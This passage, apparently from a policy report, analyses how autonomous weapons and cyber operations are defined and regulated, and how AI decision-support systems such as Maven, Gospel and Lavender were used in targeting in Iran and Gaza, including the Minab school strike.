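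Critics of the definition shared by the Pentagon, the ICRC and many campaigners call it the "standard view" and object mainly that it is too broad. It covers landmines, anti-radar missiles and missile-defence systems that are decades old. Read literally, it also covers a combat dog, or even a soldier, since both can select and engage targets. A chatbot that picks foreign internet users and sends them propaganda might qualify too. The critics also note that a strict reader could say the rules no longer apply to a temporarily broken weapon, because it can't select or engage anything.

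The "demanding view" narrows the category by adding conditions, as Britain did. Lundgren and Wood's main example is a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. It describes an AWS as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, may be able to change its own rules of operation, and is deployed to exert kinetic force against a physical target.

Lundgren and Wood object to nearly every part of this definition. "Agent" suggests someone who can bear responsibility, which no machine can. "Kinetic force" leaves out jamming and cyberattacks. If the purpose of the deployment matters, an armed drone is not an AWS on a reconnaissance flight but becomes one if its commander changes the mission halfway. Their most serious objection is that the definition makes any AWS illegal by definition. An army can't properly test a weapon that rewrites its own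 rules in the field, so the weapon would fail the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, and accepting the definition would therefore mean accepting a ban.

One proposal keeps the standard definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) with two changes. It defines an AWS as a "machine-based" weapon system that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, while "if properly functioning" keeps malfunctioning weapons within the definition. Drafters then add modules to suit their purpose, such as the level of autonomy, the functions the system performs alone, whether it targets people or objects, and whether its designers meant it to be lethal. Other modules cover movement, swarming, explosive force, electronic warfare, cyber operations and information warfare. A treaty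 could thus cover only lethal, anti-personnel AWS, while a navy's safety manual could use a different set of modules.

The argument about illegality is strong against China's criteria, which require a weapon to learn in unexpected ways. It is weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard, who wrote only that an AWS "may" be able to change its rules. They strictly require only a change of internal state, and Phalanx arguably meets that requirement when it switches from searching to tracking. The broken-weapon problem is real but easy to fix. American firearms law, for example, covers weapons "designed to" fire as well as those that will.

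The revised definition is still about as broad as the old one. Whether it includes a landmine depends on whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything. Lundgren and Wood rely on the modules to narrow it, while the Pentagon narrows its directive with a list of exclusions, which is less elegant but already works. Modules do have the advantage of showing everyone what a drafter has included or left out.

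One of Lundgren and Wood's modules reads "with autonomy of level n", but they don't supply a scale for n, and agreeing on one would restart the old argument about what autonomy is. The base definition requires a weapon to identify, select and engage, but the module for functions lets drafters replace those verbs. If they write "track", the definition covers the Ukrainian drone whose pilot marked the target, which the base definition excludes. So a module can widen a norm as well as narrow it. That may be useful to someone who wants to regulate such drones, but drafters could easily do it without noticing.

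The modular scheme is best understood as a checklist for drafters. Lundgren and Wood say they aren't trying to settle which weapons should be legal. States will have to argue about that whichever definition they start from.

### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

The most popular approach has two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with weapons designed or used to target people. It would allow the rest but limit what types of target they may strike, how long, how widely and how often they may strike, and where armies may use them. The user would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Negotiators in Geneva have worked since 2024 on a text that combines prohibitions with regulations.

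Many governments support the two tiers but disagree about what to put in the first. The United States and several allies proposed in 2023 to prohibit what existing law already forbids, such as a weapon that its user can't direct at a military objective. China proposed in 2022 to treat AWS with its five characteristics as "unacceptable" and other AWS as acceptable. Only the ICRC's version would create a substantial new ban. The American version might help commanders understand the law but wouldn't ban anything they may lawfully use today, and the Chinese version would prohibit almost no actual weapon.

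The second tier would probably change little for Phalanx, which has a human supervisor, shoots at objects and protects a small area. It could change a lot for the Harpy. A limit of twenty minutes over empty desert is very different from one of three hours over a city, even if the weapon and its profile are the same. Regulators could set such limits without deciding how intelligent the software is, though rivals would find them hard to verify.

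### Weapons aimed at people

A sensor can recognise a tank by its appearance, whatever its crew intends. People are harder to classify. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his sheep or a policeman, and a soldier becomes unlawful to attack once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Uniforms help, but a sensor that recognises a uniform will also recognise it on a wounded soldier. Those who want a ban conclude that no target profile can specify who may lawfully be killed. Many of them also object in principle to a machine killing a person because he matched a pattern, however good its sensors are.

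Opponents of a ban reply that people make these mistakes too, especially when they are frightened or tired. They add that some settings require less judgment. An automatic gun covering a fenced minefield at night, where no civilian has any reason to be, doesn't need to tell civilians from soldiers. This is their best example, but it depends on civilians staying away, and a soldier may still cross the minefield to surrender.

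A ban on anti-personnel AWS also wouldn't stop AWS from killing people. Lundgren and Wood point out that a weapon aimed only at vehicles can be lethal by design, since vehicles have crews. They still think the distinction is worth making, because machines recognise equipment more reliably than they judge people. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. Its exemptions from senior review cover only autonomous weapons that attack materiel, so an AWS meant to attack people needs that review unless it is waived. The United States has so far treated such weapons as needing more scrutiny, without accepting that they should be illegal.

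### The military case

Speed is the oldest argument for autonomy. A missile skimming the sea may leave a ship's crew less than a minute to react, and when several arrive together, the crew has no time to discuss each one. The war in Ukraine has made jamming an urgent argument too, because a drone that needs its pilot until the last second is useless if the enemy can cut the link. Autonomy would also ease the shortage of pilots, since an army that needs one for each drone soon runs out. Supporters add that precise weapons can spare civilians, a claim the White House memorandum makes for military AI in general.

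The argument about speed is spreading beyond defence. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine warns that faster wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Under the department's own definition of an AWS, Phalanx selects and strikes targets autonomously, so the official's statement is true only if Phalanx doesn't count as AI.

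The arguments from speed, jamming and numbers support different weapons. The need for speed justifies anti-missile guns, which almost nobody proposes to ban. Jamming justifies a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose, which the American definition doesn't treat as autonomous. Neither argument shows that an army needs drones that search for people. The argument from numbers comes closer, because one operator can supervise fifty drones only if they do much of the searching themselves. But the operator can then pay little attention to each drone, and can't recall any of them if jamming cuts the links. A state that expects to fight outnumbered may accept that risk, so this is probably the hardest argument for supporters of a strict norm to overcome.

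### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported case of an autonomous attack on people was in Libya in 2020, though such an attack may not have happened. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel listed the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries explosives, among the weapons used. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that the systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

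The panel showed that Kargu-2 drones were in Libya, and wreckage supports this. It did not publish evidence that any particular drone had chosen its own target, or attribute any particular death to a drone that had done so. The manufacturer, STM, which had an interest in saying so, said afterwards that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to. Nobody has published flight logs that would show whether any drone chose its own target. Newspapers nonetheless reported that a robot had hunted down humans on its own for the first time, which goes well beyond what the panel established.

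### Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is much better for autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Both sides jam drone links heavily and have fielded drones that keep following a target after the pilot has marked it. Companies sell the tracking software, with a small computer to run it, as an add-on for cheap drones. Estimates published in 2025 put the hit rate of drones with such autonomy at 70 to 80%, compared with 10 to 20% for those flown by hand. The armies haven't released the strike records behind these figures, but the advantage under jamming is plausible.

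Ukraine's security service said that in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, pilots flew the drones with help from AI, and some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route to a designated target. If the account is accurate, people selected the target aircraft and software completed those strikes. The Pentagon's definition would class that as semi-autonomous, although news reports often called the operation an AI attack.

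Claims that drones choose their own targets are hard to confirm. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out a small number of strikes without human control, but Saker had a commercial interest in the claim. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, used AI to search for and select targets, and listed the parts found in a captured one, including an Nvidia computer module. The module is powerful enough to run image-recognition software on board, so the capability is credible. But it would also be useful for navigation without satellites, and its presence doesn't show whether the drone selected its own target on a given flight.

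Wreckage can reveal a processor, and video from the drone can show a box around a truck, but neither shows whether a pilot or the software put the box there. The mission log would show this, but the army that holds it has little reason to publish it. A norm based on whether software selected the target therefore depends on a fact that outsiders can seldom check, even after they recover the drone.

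## Cyber operations by states, 2013 to 2025

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace, but states have been agreeing on separate rules for cyber operations since 2013, long before AI agents could carry them out. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) uses "cyber operations" for state activities including theft, espionage, disruption and military attacks. The existing rules deal mainly with disruption and attack, and barely cover espionage.

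### Eleven voluntary norms

Russia brought information security to the United Nations in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*. Small groups of governmental experts, separate from the GGE on autonomous weapons in Geneva, did much of the later work. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) reports that one of these groups first recognised in 2013 that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers and networks.

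Two years later, experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), states should:

- (a) cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure;
- (b) consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the culprit;
- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
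- (d) help each other prosecute terrorists and criminals;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not damage critical infrastructure;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
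- (j) encourage people to report software flaws responsibly;
- (k) not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity.

Most of these norms concern cooperation and self-protection. Only (f) and (k) put particular targets off limits. Norm (k) is the simpler of the two. It protects the emergency response teams that repair networks after an attack, and is a little like the protection of medics in war. Norm (f) protects far more, but with several qualifications.

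### The qualifiers in norm (f)

Norm (f) covers activity that a state conducts or knowingly supports "contrary to its obligations under international law". It applies only to activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of that infrastructure in serving the public. The norm doesn't mention any technology, so it would also apply to an operation run by an AI agent.

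The reference to international law limits norm (f) most. In wartime, an army that meets the rules on targeting may lawfully shut down a power line that feeds an enemy radar, and norm (f) doesn't forbid this even if the line also serves a town. The experts wrote that norms in general do not "seek to limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law". A state accused of breaching norm (f) can therefore reply that it broke no law, and the dispute is then about what the law forbids.

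The word "intentionally" clearly applies to damage, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the second half of the sentence, which covers impairment. If it does, a state that disables a foreign port by accident has kept to the norm. If it doesn't, any unlawful operation that impairs the port's service to the public is a breach, even if no one meant to affect the port. Whether the norm covers effects beyond those authorised depends almost entirely on which reading is right.

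Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The United Nations guidance of 2021 gives examples such as energy, water, health care, education, finance and elections, and adds that states may designate others. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, noted before the 2015 report came out that the United States recognised 16 critical sectors, including the defence industry. A missile factory is an obvious military objective in a war, yet it can count as critical infrastructure under the norm. A long list of sectors also makes it harder for a foreign planner to know where the limits are.

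### A permanent forum and no new norms

The General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by the 2015 report. From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to every UN member debated the norms in eleven sessions, where delegations spoke about them more than 800 times. Most wanted to put the existing norms into practice, while a smaller group wanted new norms or a treaty. Some delegations proposed norms on AI, but no proposal for a new norm won consensus. This account is from Kastelic (2026), *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*.

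United Nations member states adopted the *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) on 11 July 2025. They reaffirmed the eleven norms and each state's right to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. They also reaffirmed that international law applies, but postponed most of the debate over how it applies.

IHL was among the hardest subjects. China and Cuba argued that applying it to cyberspace would encourage states to treat cyberspace as a battlefield, as Gronke and Steinbrecher report. Other states wanted to cite a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations that the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent had adopted by consensus in October 2024, but the reference was dropped during drafting. The adopted text still reaffirms that international law applies, and it repeats a 2021 passage on IHL that recalls the principles of humanity, necessity,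 proportionality and distinction and calls for more study of how and when they apply. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) therefore overstates the loss when it complains that the chair also removed agreed language on the applicability of international law.

The working group's main achievement was a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the United Nations General Assembly later endorsed. It has a plenary session each year and a review conference every five years. Digital Watch's calendar for 2026 lists an organisational session in March, a plenary in July and meetings of two thematic groups from 7 to 11 December. One group covers security problems in general and the other helps states build their capacities. An earlier draft proposed a third group on international law. Global Partners Digital reports that European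 states and the United States worried it would be used to negotiate a treaty, and the next draft omitted it.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

Because the strictest targeting rules apply only to acts of violence, a great deal depends on whether a cyber operation is violent enough. (An "armed attack", which gives a state the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, is a separate idea with a separate threshold.)

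The best-known definition of a cyber attack comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual, first published in 2013 with a second edition in 2017, defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. An operation that makes a turbine tear itself apart is therefore an attack, just as bombing the turbine would be.

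The lawyers disagreed about whether a machine that stops working but shows no visible damage counts as damaged. Most said it does if repairing it means replacing physical parts. Some of them would also count a machine that needed its operating system reinstalled, and a few thought any loss of use was enough.

Israel takes the narrowest position on which cyber operations count as attacks. In 2020 its deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage, and that loss of function alone is not enough. The ICRC takes the broad view that an operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict is an attack. France said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the targeted system can no longer provide its service, even temporarily. Germany in 2021 and Costa Rica in 2023 also rejected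 a requirement of physical damage. The United States has taken a less clear position, though under its military manual a brief, minor disruption of internet service is not an attack.

The ICRC's best textual argument is that the definition of a military objective includes "neutralization" alongside destruction and capture, which suggests that the drafters thought an attack could disable something without breaking it. Supporters of the narrow reading reply that armies have long jammed enemy radios without anyone calling it an attack. They can also argue that if a broad definition rules out the milder option of switching off a civilian system for an hour, a commander might bomb a nearby military target instead. That is a real drawback, but the narrow reading has a larger one, because it would let an army disable every bank in a country without having to weigh the harm to civilians under the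 proportionality rule.

### Whether data is an object

Suppose an intruder deletes a country's land register and its backups but leaves every computer undamaged and running. The targeting rules protect civilian "objects", so they cover the deletion only if the register itself is an object.

Most of the Tallinn lawyers thought data was not an object under the law of armed conflict, because it is intangible and an older ICRC commentary had described an object as something visible and tangible. Israel agrees, and Denmark's 2016 military manual takes a similar view of data in general. A minority of the Tallinn lawyers would protect data that civilians depend on, such as social security records and bank accounts. France extends protection to civilian content data, and Costa Rica holds that civilian data are civilian objects. The ICRC argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not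 reduce their protection.

The ICRC's argument is persuasive for land registers and medical records. It is harder to apply to all data, because changing a slogan on a ministry's website would then count as damaging a civilian object. Protecting only essential data avoids this problem, but states would have to agree on what is essential, and they have had trouble agreeing on that for infrastructure.

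### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday, malicious software later named NotPetya spread from an accounting program that many businesses used to file taxes in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but paying did not restore them. It disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries, power companies, airports and hospitals, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand.

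Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the same accounting program, and the malware spread across borders through their internal networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost control of bookings and many port terminals, and its staff reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. Maersk put its loss at up to $300 million. FedEx lost about $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT Express, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The American government estimated the worldwide total at more than $10 billion. It has not published the calculation, but the companies' figures make a total in the billions credible.

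In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya malware, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other operations. Russia denies responsibility. If the accusation is right, the officers' apparent target was Ukraine, with which Russia had been in conflict since 2014. Nobody outside the Russian government knows what the officers had permission to do. The losses in Denmark and the United States went beyond their authorisation if their superiors approved damage only in Ukraine, but not if the superiors expected the software to spread and accepted that. The software also reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft, which suggests that somebody misjudged the spread, though the government might have tolerated some harm at home.

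The operation did not involve AI. The software followed fixed instructions and copied itself from one machine to the next, and its operators could not recall it. Authorising an attack on only one country does little to confine it there if the weapon cannot detect which country it is in.

Lawyers would judge the operation very differently depending on how they define an attack, even if they agree that it was part of the armed conflict.

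**Physical damage.** Most of the computers NotPetya hit worked again after technicians reinstalled the software. On Israel's reading, NotPetya was probably not an attack, unless its planners should have expected injuries, for example in hospitals. If it was not an attack, the rules on proportionality and precautions in attack would not apply, but Russia would still have had to respect hospitals, which have special protection, and take constant care to spare civilians.

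The ICRC and France treat loss of function as enough to make a cyber operation an attack, and on that reading the operation clearly was one. The Tallinn Manual lawyers who count having to reinstall an operating system as damage would agree. The operation hit banks and other civilian businesses, which breaches the rule of distinction unless each was a military objective, and most plainly were not. It was probably also indiscriminate, because its effects could not be limited to lawful targets.

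For those who hold that the law protects civilian data as an object, destroying companies' records was unlawful damage in itself, even where the computers were working again by evening.

Norm (f) depends on the same dispute. Ukrainian banks and power companies are critical infrastructure on almost any list, and the damage there looks intentional. But the norm applies only if the operation also broke international law. A lawyer who takes the narrow view of attacks may need to show that it broke another rule, such as respect for sovereignty, and states disagree about that too. In February 2018 a British minister said that NotPetya showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. That May, the British attorney general said he was not persuaded that sovereignty provided a specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. For the Danish port terminals, it is also unclear whether "intentionally"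 applies to impairment as well as to damage.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Outside analysts estimate that it wrecked about 1,000. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged responsibility.

Stuxnet's designers took great care to limit its harm, programming it to damage only industrial equipment arranged as at Natanz and to stop spreading after a set date in June 2012. A 1907 rule similarly requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour, though Stuxnet's designers allowed years. The software still spread beyond Natanz, and by September 2010 it had infected roughly 100,000 computers in more than 150 countries, although most of the infected machines were in Iran. Owners had to clean their machines, but no other plant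 is known to have suffered the damage done at Natanz.

Stuxnet also spread beyond its apparent target, but with far milder consequences than NotPetya. Limiting where software can do damage matters more than limiting where it can spread, because designers can check the limit on damage in advance much more reliably.

Stuxnet broke machinery, so in an armed conflict it would count as an attack under every reading of the legal definition. NotPetya did much more harm to civilians, but it may not count under the narrowest reading, which requires physical damage. A restraint norm that used the physical-damage test would cover Stuxnet but could miss NotPetya, the more reckless operation.

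### Spying

No general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime, although spies usually break the law of the country they spy on. In war, gathering intelligence is not an attack. The UN norms mostly do not cover espionage, since a spy who copies a power company's files does not damage the company or impair its service. Norm (e) comes closest to limiting it because it refers to privacy, and the 2021 guidance criticises arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance.

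Governments leave spying out of these norms because they do it themselves and intend to continue. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken the records of more than 21 million people from its federal personnel office. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said that American agencies would not have hesitated to do the same. The United States did want to forbid stealing trade secrets to help a state's own companies. Just Security lists this ban among the norms under discussion before the 2015 report, but it isn't among the eleven norms in that report. The United States and China made a separate commitment on it in September 2015, and the G20 endorsed the idea in November.

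Unauthorised access to a network is the first step in both spying and sabotage, and an intruder who has it can often choose between them later. A norm forbidding such access would in theory avoid the argument about damage, but it would also forbid cyber-espionage. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. The agencies had not caught the intruders cutting off water supplies, and inferred their purpose partly from the choice of targets, since a water utility holds little information of value to spies.

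An access rule that forbade all intrusion would outlaw espionage, so the major powers would either refuse to sign it or sign it without intending to comply. With an exemption for espionage, every intruder found in a power grid would claim to be spying. A narrower rule might bar access only to the control systems of places with little intelligence value, such as waterworks and hospitals. This is more plausible, but military planners would object that they have to study an enemy's power grid in peacetime to be able to disable it precisely in a war.

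### Whether the norms matter

Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua argue that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace because states don't have to follow them. Russia adds that the norms benefit states with more advanced capabilities. Kastelic reports that Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States reply that the problem is compliance, and that a new treaty would not solve it.

There is plenty of evidence of non-compliance. Meyer (2026), a former Canadian ambassador who advises the ICT4Peace Foundation, writes that states have often broken the norms, for example by placing malware in rivals' power grids and water systems. But the norms leave much open, and malware that has not yet damaged or impaired anything may not breach norm (f). NotPetya is a better example of a breach. If the attribution is correct, Russia launched it two years after its own expert had agreed to the norm, which makes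 it hard to accept Russia's complaint that the problem is the norms' voluntary status.

A treaty would give victims a firmer legal claim, but it would not identify their attackers or settle what "intentionally" means. Negotiating one might also do harm. Global Partners Digital reports that in March 2023 Russia and Iran said accountability for peacetime attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, depended on a binding agreement. On that view, states could avoid accountability while the talks lasted.

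The norms have had some use as a standard for accusations. Governments that blame another state for attacking a hospital or a power company can cite a text that the accused state's diplomats have accepted. In 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on a Russian military intelligence unit over NotPetya, though the penalty was small compared with the losses. No one can count the operations, if any, that states called off because of the norms.

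Meyer favours a peer review like the one at the UN Human Rights Council, in which states would examine how others carry out their commitments. This would work poorly for secret operations because no government will describe them to its rivals. Reviewers could still ask each state whether it counts an operation that causes loss of function as an attack, and whether it thinks norm (f) covers accidental impairment. Governments can answer both questions without revealing an operation, and many have yet to do so.

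## Model-assisted planning and target selection, 2017 to 2026

Decision-support systems (DSS) can recommend targets, but a person reads the recommendation and gives the order. Because the software doesn't carry out the attack, the argument over what counts as a cyber attack hardly affects it. Partly because a person gives the order, governments long left DSS out of their talks on autonomous weapons. Then staffs using such software struck hundreds of targets a day in Gaza and Iran, and critics asked how much of the decision people were still making.

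### From sensor to strike order

Suppose an army is looking for a mobile missile launcher. A drone films a long truck under some trees, a radar satellite detects a metal object of about the right length, and a listening post picks up a signal from a type of radio that launcher crews carry. Image-recognition software marks the truck in the film. The DSS compares the three reports by place and time and, if they agree closely enough, merges them into one entry on a map. It ranks that entry against others by criteria the staff have set, and lists the aircraft or artillery that could hit it. An officer chooses one and gives the order. The software then compares pictures from before and after the strike.

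Each step can introduce a different error. The image software may misidentify a logging truck as a launcher. The merging step may attach a radio signal to the wrong truck. The ranking may correctly rate a launcher's importance but use last month's location. The officer sees one symbol on a map and has to open the separate reports to find these errors.

Armies accept these risks because they collect far more data than their analysts can look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

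Large language models generate text and can do many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. They now let an officer question the system in ordinary English, for example about which supply routes the enemy has used since Tuesday, and get a summary with proposed courses of action. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections that image software has already made. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published the measurements behind either number.

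Language models also produce output that is harder to check than that of image software. When image software draws a box around a truck, an analyst can check it by looking inside the box. To find one outdated or invented detail among nine correct ones in a language model's paragraph, the analyst has to read the underlying reports, which takes up much of the time the summary saved.

### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

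The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts with drone footage (Pigman, *AI at war*, 2026). Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which handles every step from detection to strike order in one program. An analyst sees a yellow box around a possible target, confirms the label, compares nearby aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

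By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Late that year Palantir added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. By September all the American combatant commands were using it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes plans to extend it to logistics, troop readiness and budgeting. A norm that named Maven would therefore cover these uses as well as strikes. To exclude them, it would have to name a function instead, such as nominating targets.

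The best published evidence of how much labour Maven saves comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of the targeting cell for the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000. Each target would then get about a hundredth of the staff time. This overstates the loss of attention, because the 2003 cell spent most of its time collecting data. If it spent only Cukor's 3% on analysis, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 would do full-time. Twenty people using Maven would then give each target about a third of the analysis time it got in 2003, or less if they also had other work.

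Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data indicating that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported similar figures in 2024 and put human analysts at 84%. An analyst is supposed to check each label, and these figures show why that matters, though the software has probably improved since then.

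### What officials and reporters say about Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system.

In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says the operation used Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. A spokesperson added that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next, and that the system at one point processed about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a day. If CSIS's estimate of 80,000 users is right, that is an average of 250,000 tokens each, roughly what a heavy user of a commercial coding tool uses.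 The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the text was for, so it could have been target lists, fuel schedules or summaries of meetings.

According to the Washington Post, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the military used Claude in the attack even though President Trump had told agencies to stop working with Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms.

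International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon admitted Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, also played a direct part in the strikes, over 96 hours. This seems to conflict with CSIS's statement that Anthropic had supplied all of Maven's language features up to then. The two accounts could both be true if Grok ran on a system other than Maven.

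If the claim about legal justifications is right, it matters more than which company's model was used. A lawyer who starts from a finished draft has to find reasons against a strike rather than reasons for it, usually with less time than a lawyer who starts from a blank page. None of these accounts gives the number of recommendations that officers rejected, which would best show how they used the software.

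### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from more than 150 to more than 170. The school building had once been part of the adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall had separated the two for about a decade, and the school had its own website.

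Early accounts blamed people for the error. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and former officers told Semafor that humans had supplied Maven with stale data. In May, Klare (2026) judged in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that AI's role was still unclear.

In October, Bloomberg published a fuller account from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises it. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. The officials also described a rushed schedule. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan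 Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

The Pentagon has not released the investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials intend to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Until it appears, the finding about over-reliance on AI rests on anonymous sources.

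The March and October accounts are compatible. Some people failed to update a database entry, and others assumed the software would detect the error. Nothing published so far suggests that a program chose the school independently of that entry.

The mistake was already in the order, but whether the strike exceeded its authorisation depends on what the commander approved. The missiles stayed within the authorisation if he approved a set of coordinates, but went outside it if he approved an attack on a Guard facility, because no such facility was there.

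### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used at least two systems to nominate targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures. According to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The military has been fairly open about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 the new system produced 100 in a day. In November 2023 the military announced it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the next war, or more than 400 a day. It says Gospel only recommends targets, which analysts then examine. Blanchard and Bruun accept that a person formally authorises each strike, but note reports that the system is set up to move from recommendation to attack quickly and with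 as little friction as possible.

Lavender is much more disputed. In April 2024 Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army had manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. Officers then approved strikes on junior suspects after about 20 seconds each, spent mostly confirming that the target was a man. One officer said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a suspect entered his home.

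The Israeli military denies much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The denial is partly about what to call the system, since a database that combines phone records and contacts into a score would do much of what Abraham describes. But the two sides also disagree about how targets were verified. The officers say the check took 20 seconds, while the military says its rules required a proper one. Both could be right, because soldiers don't always follow rules. Outsiders can't tell without the approval records.

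### What twenty seconds buys

If the officers' figures are accurate, approving 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong.

Checking that a target is male removes only the women from the 3,700 people the software wrongly marked. Even if a fifth of them were women, a generous assumption, the check would remove 740 and leave 2,960 men. It could not clear a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone, because it did not examine what he did.

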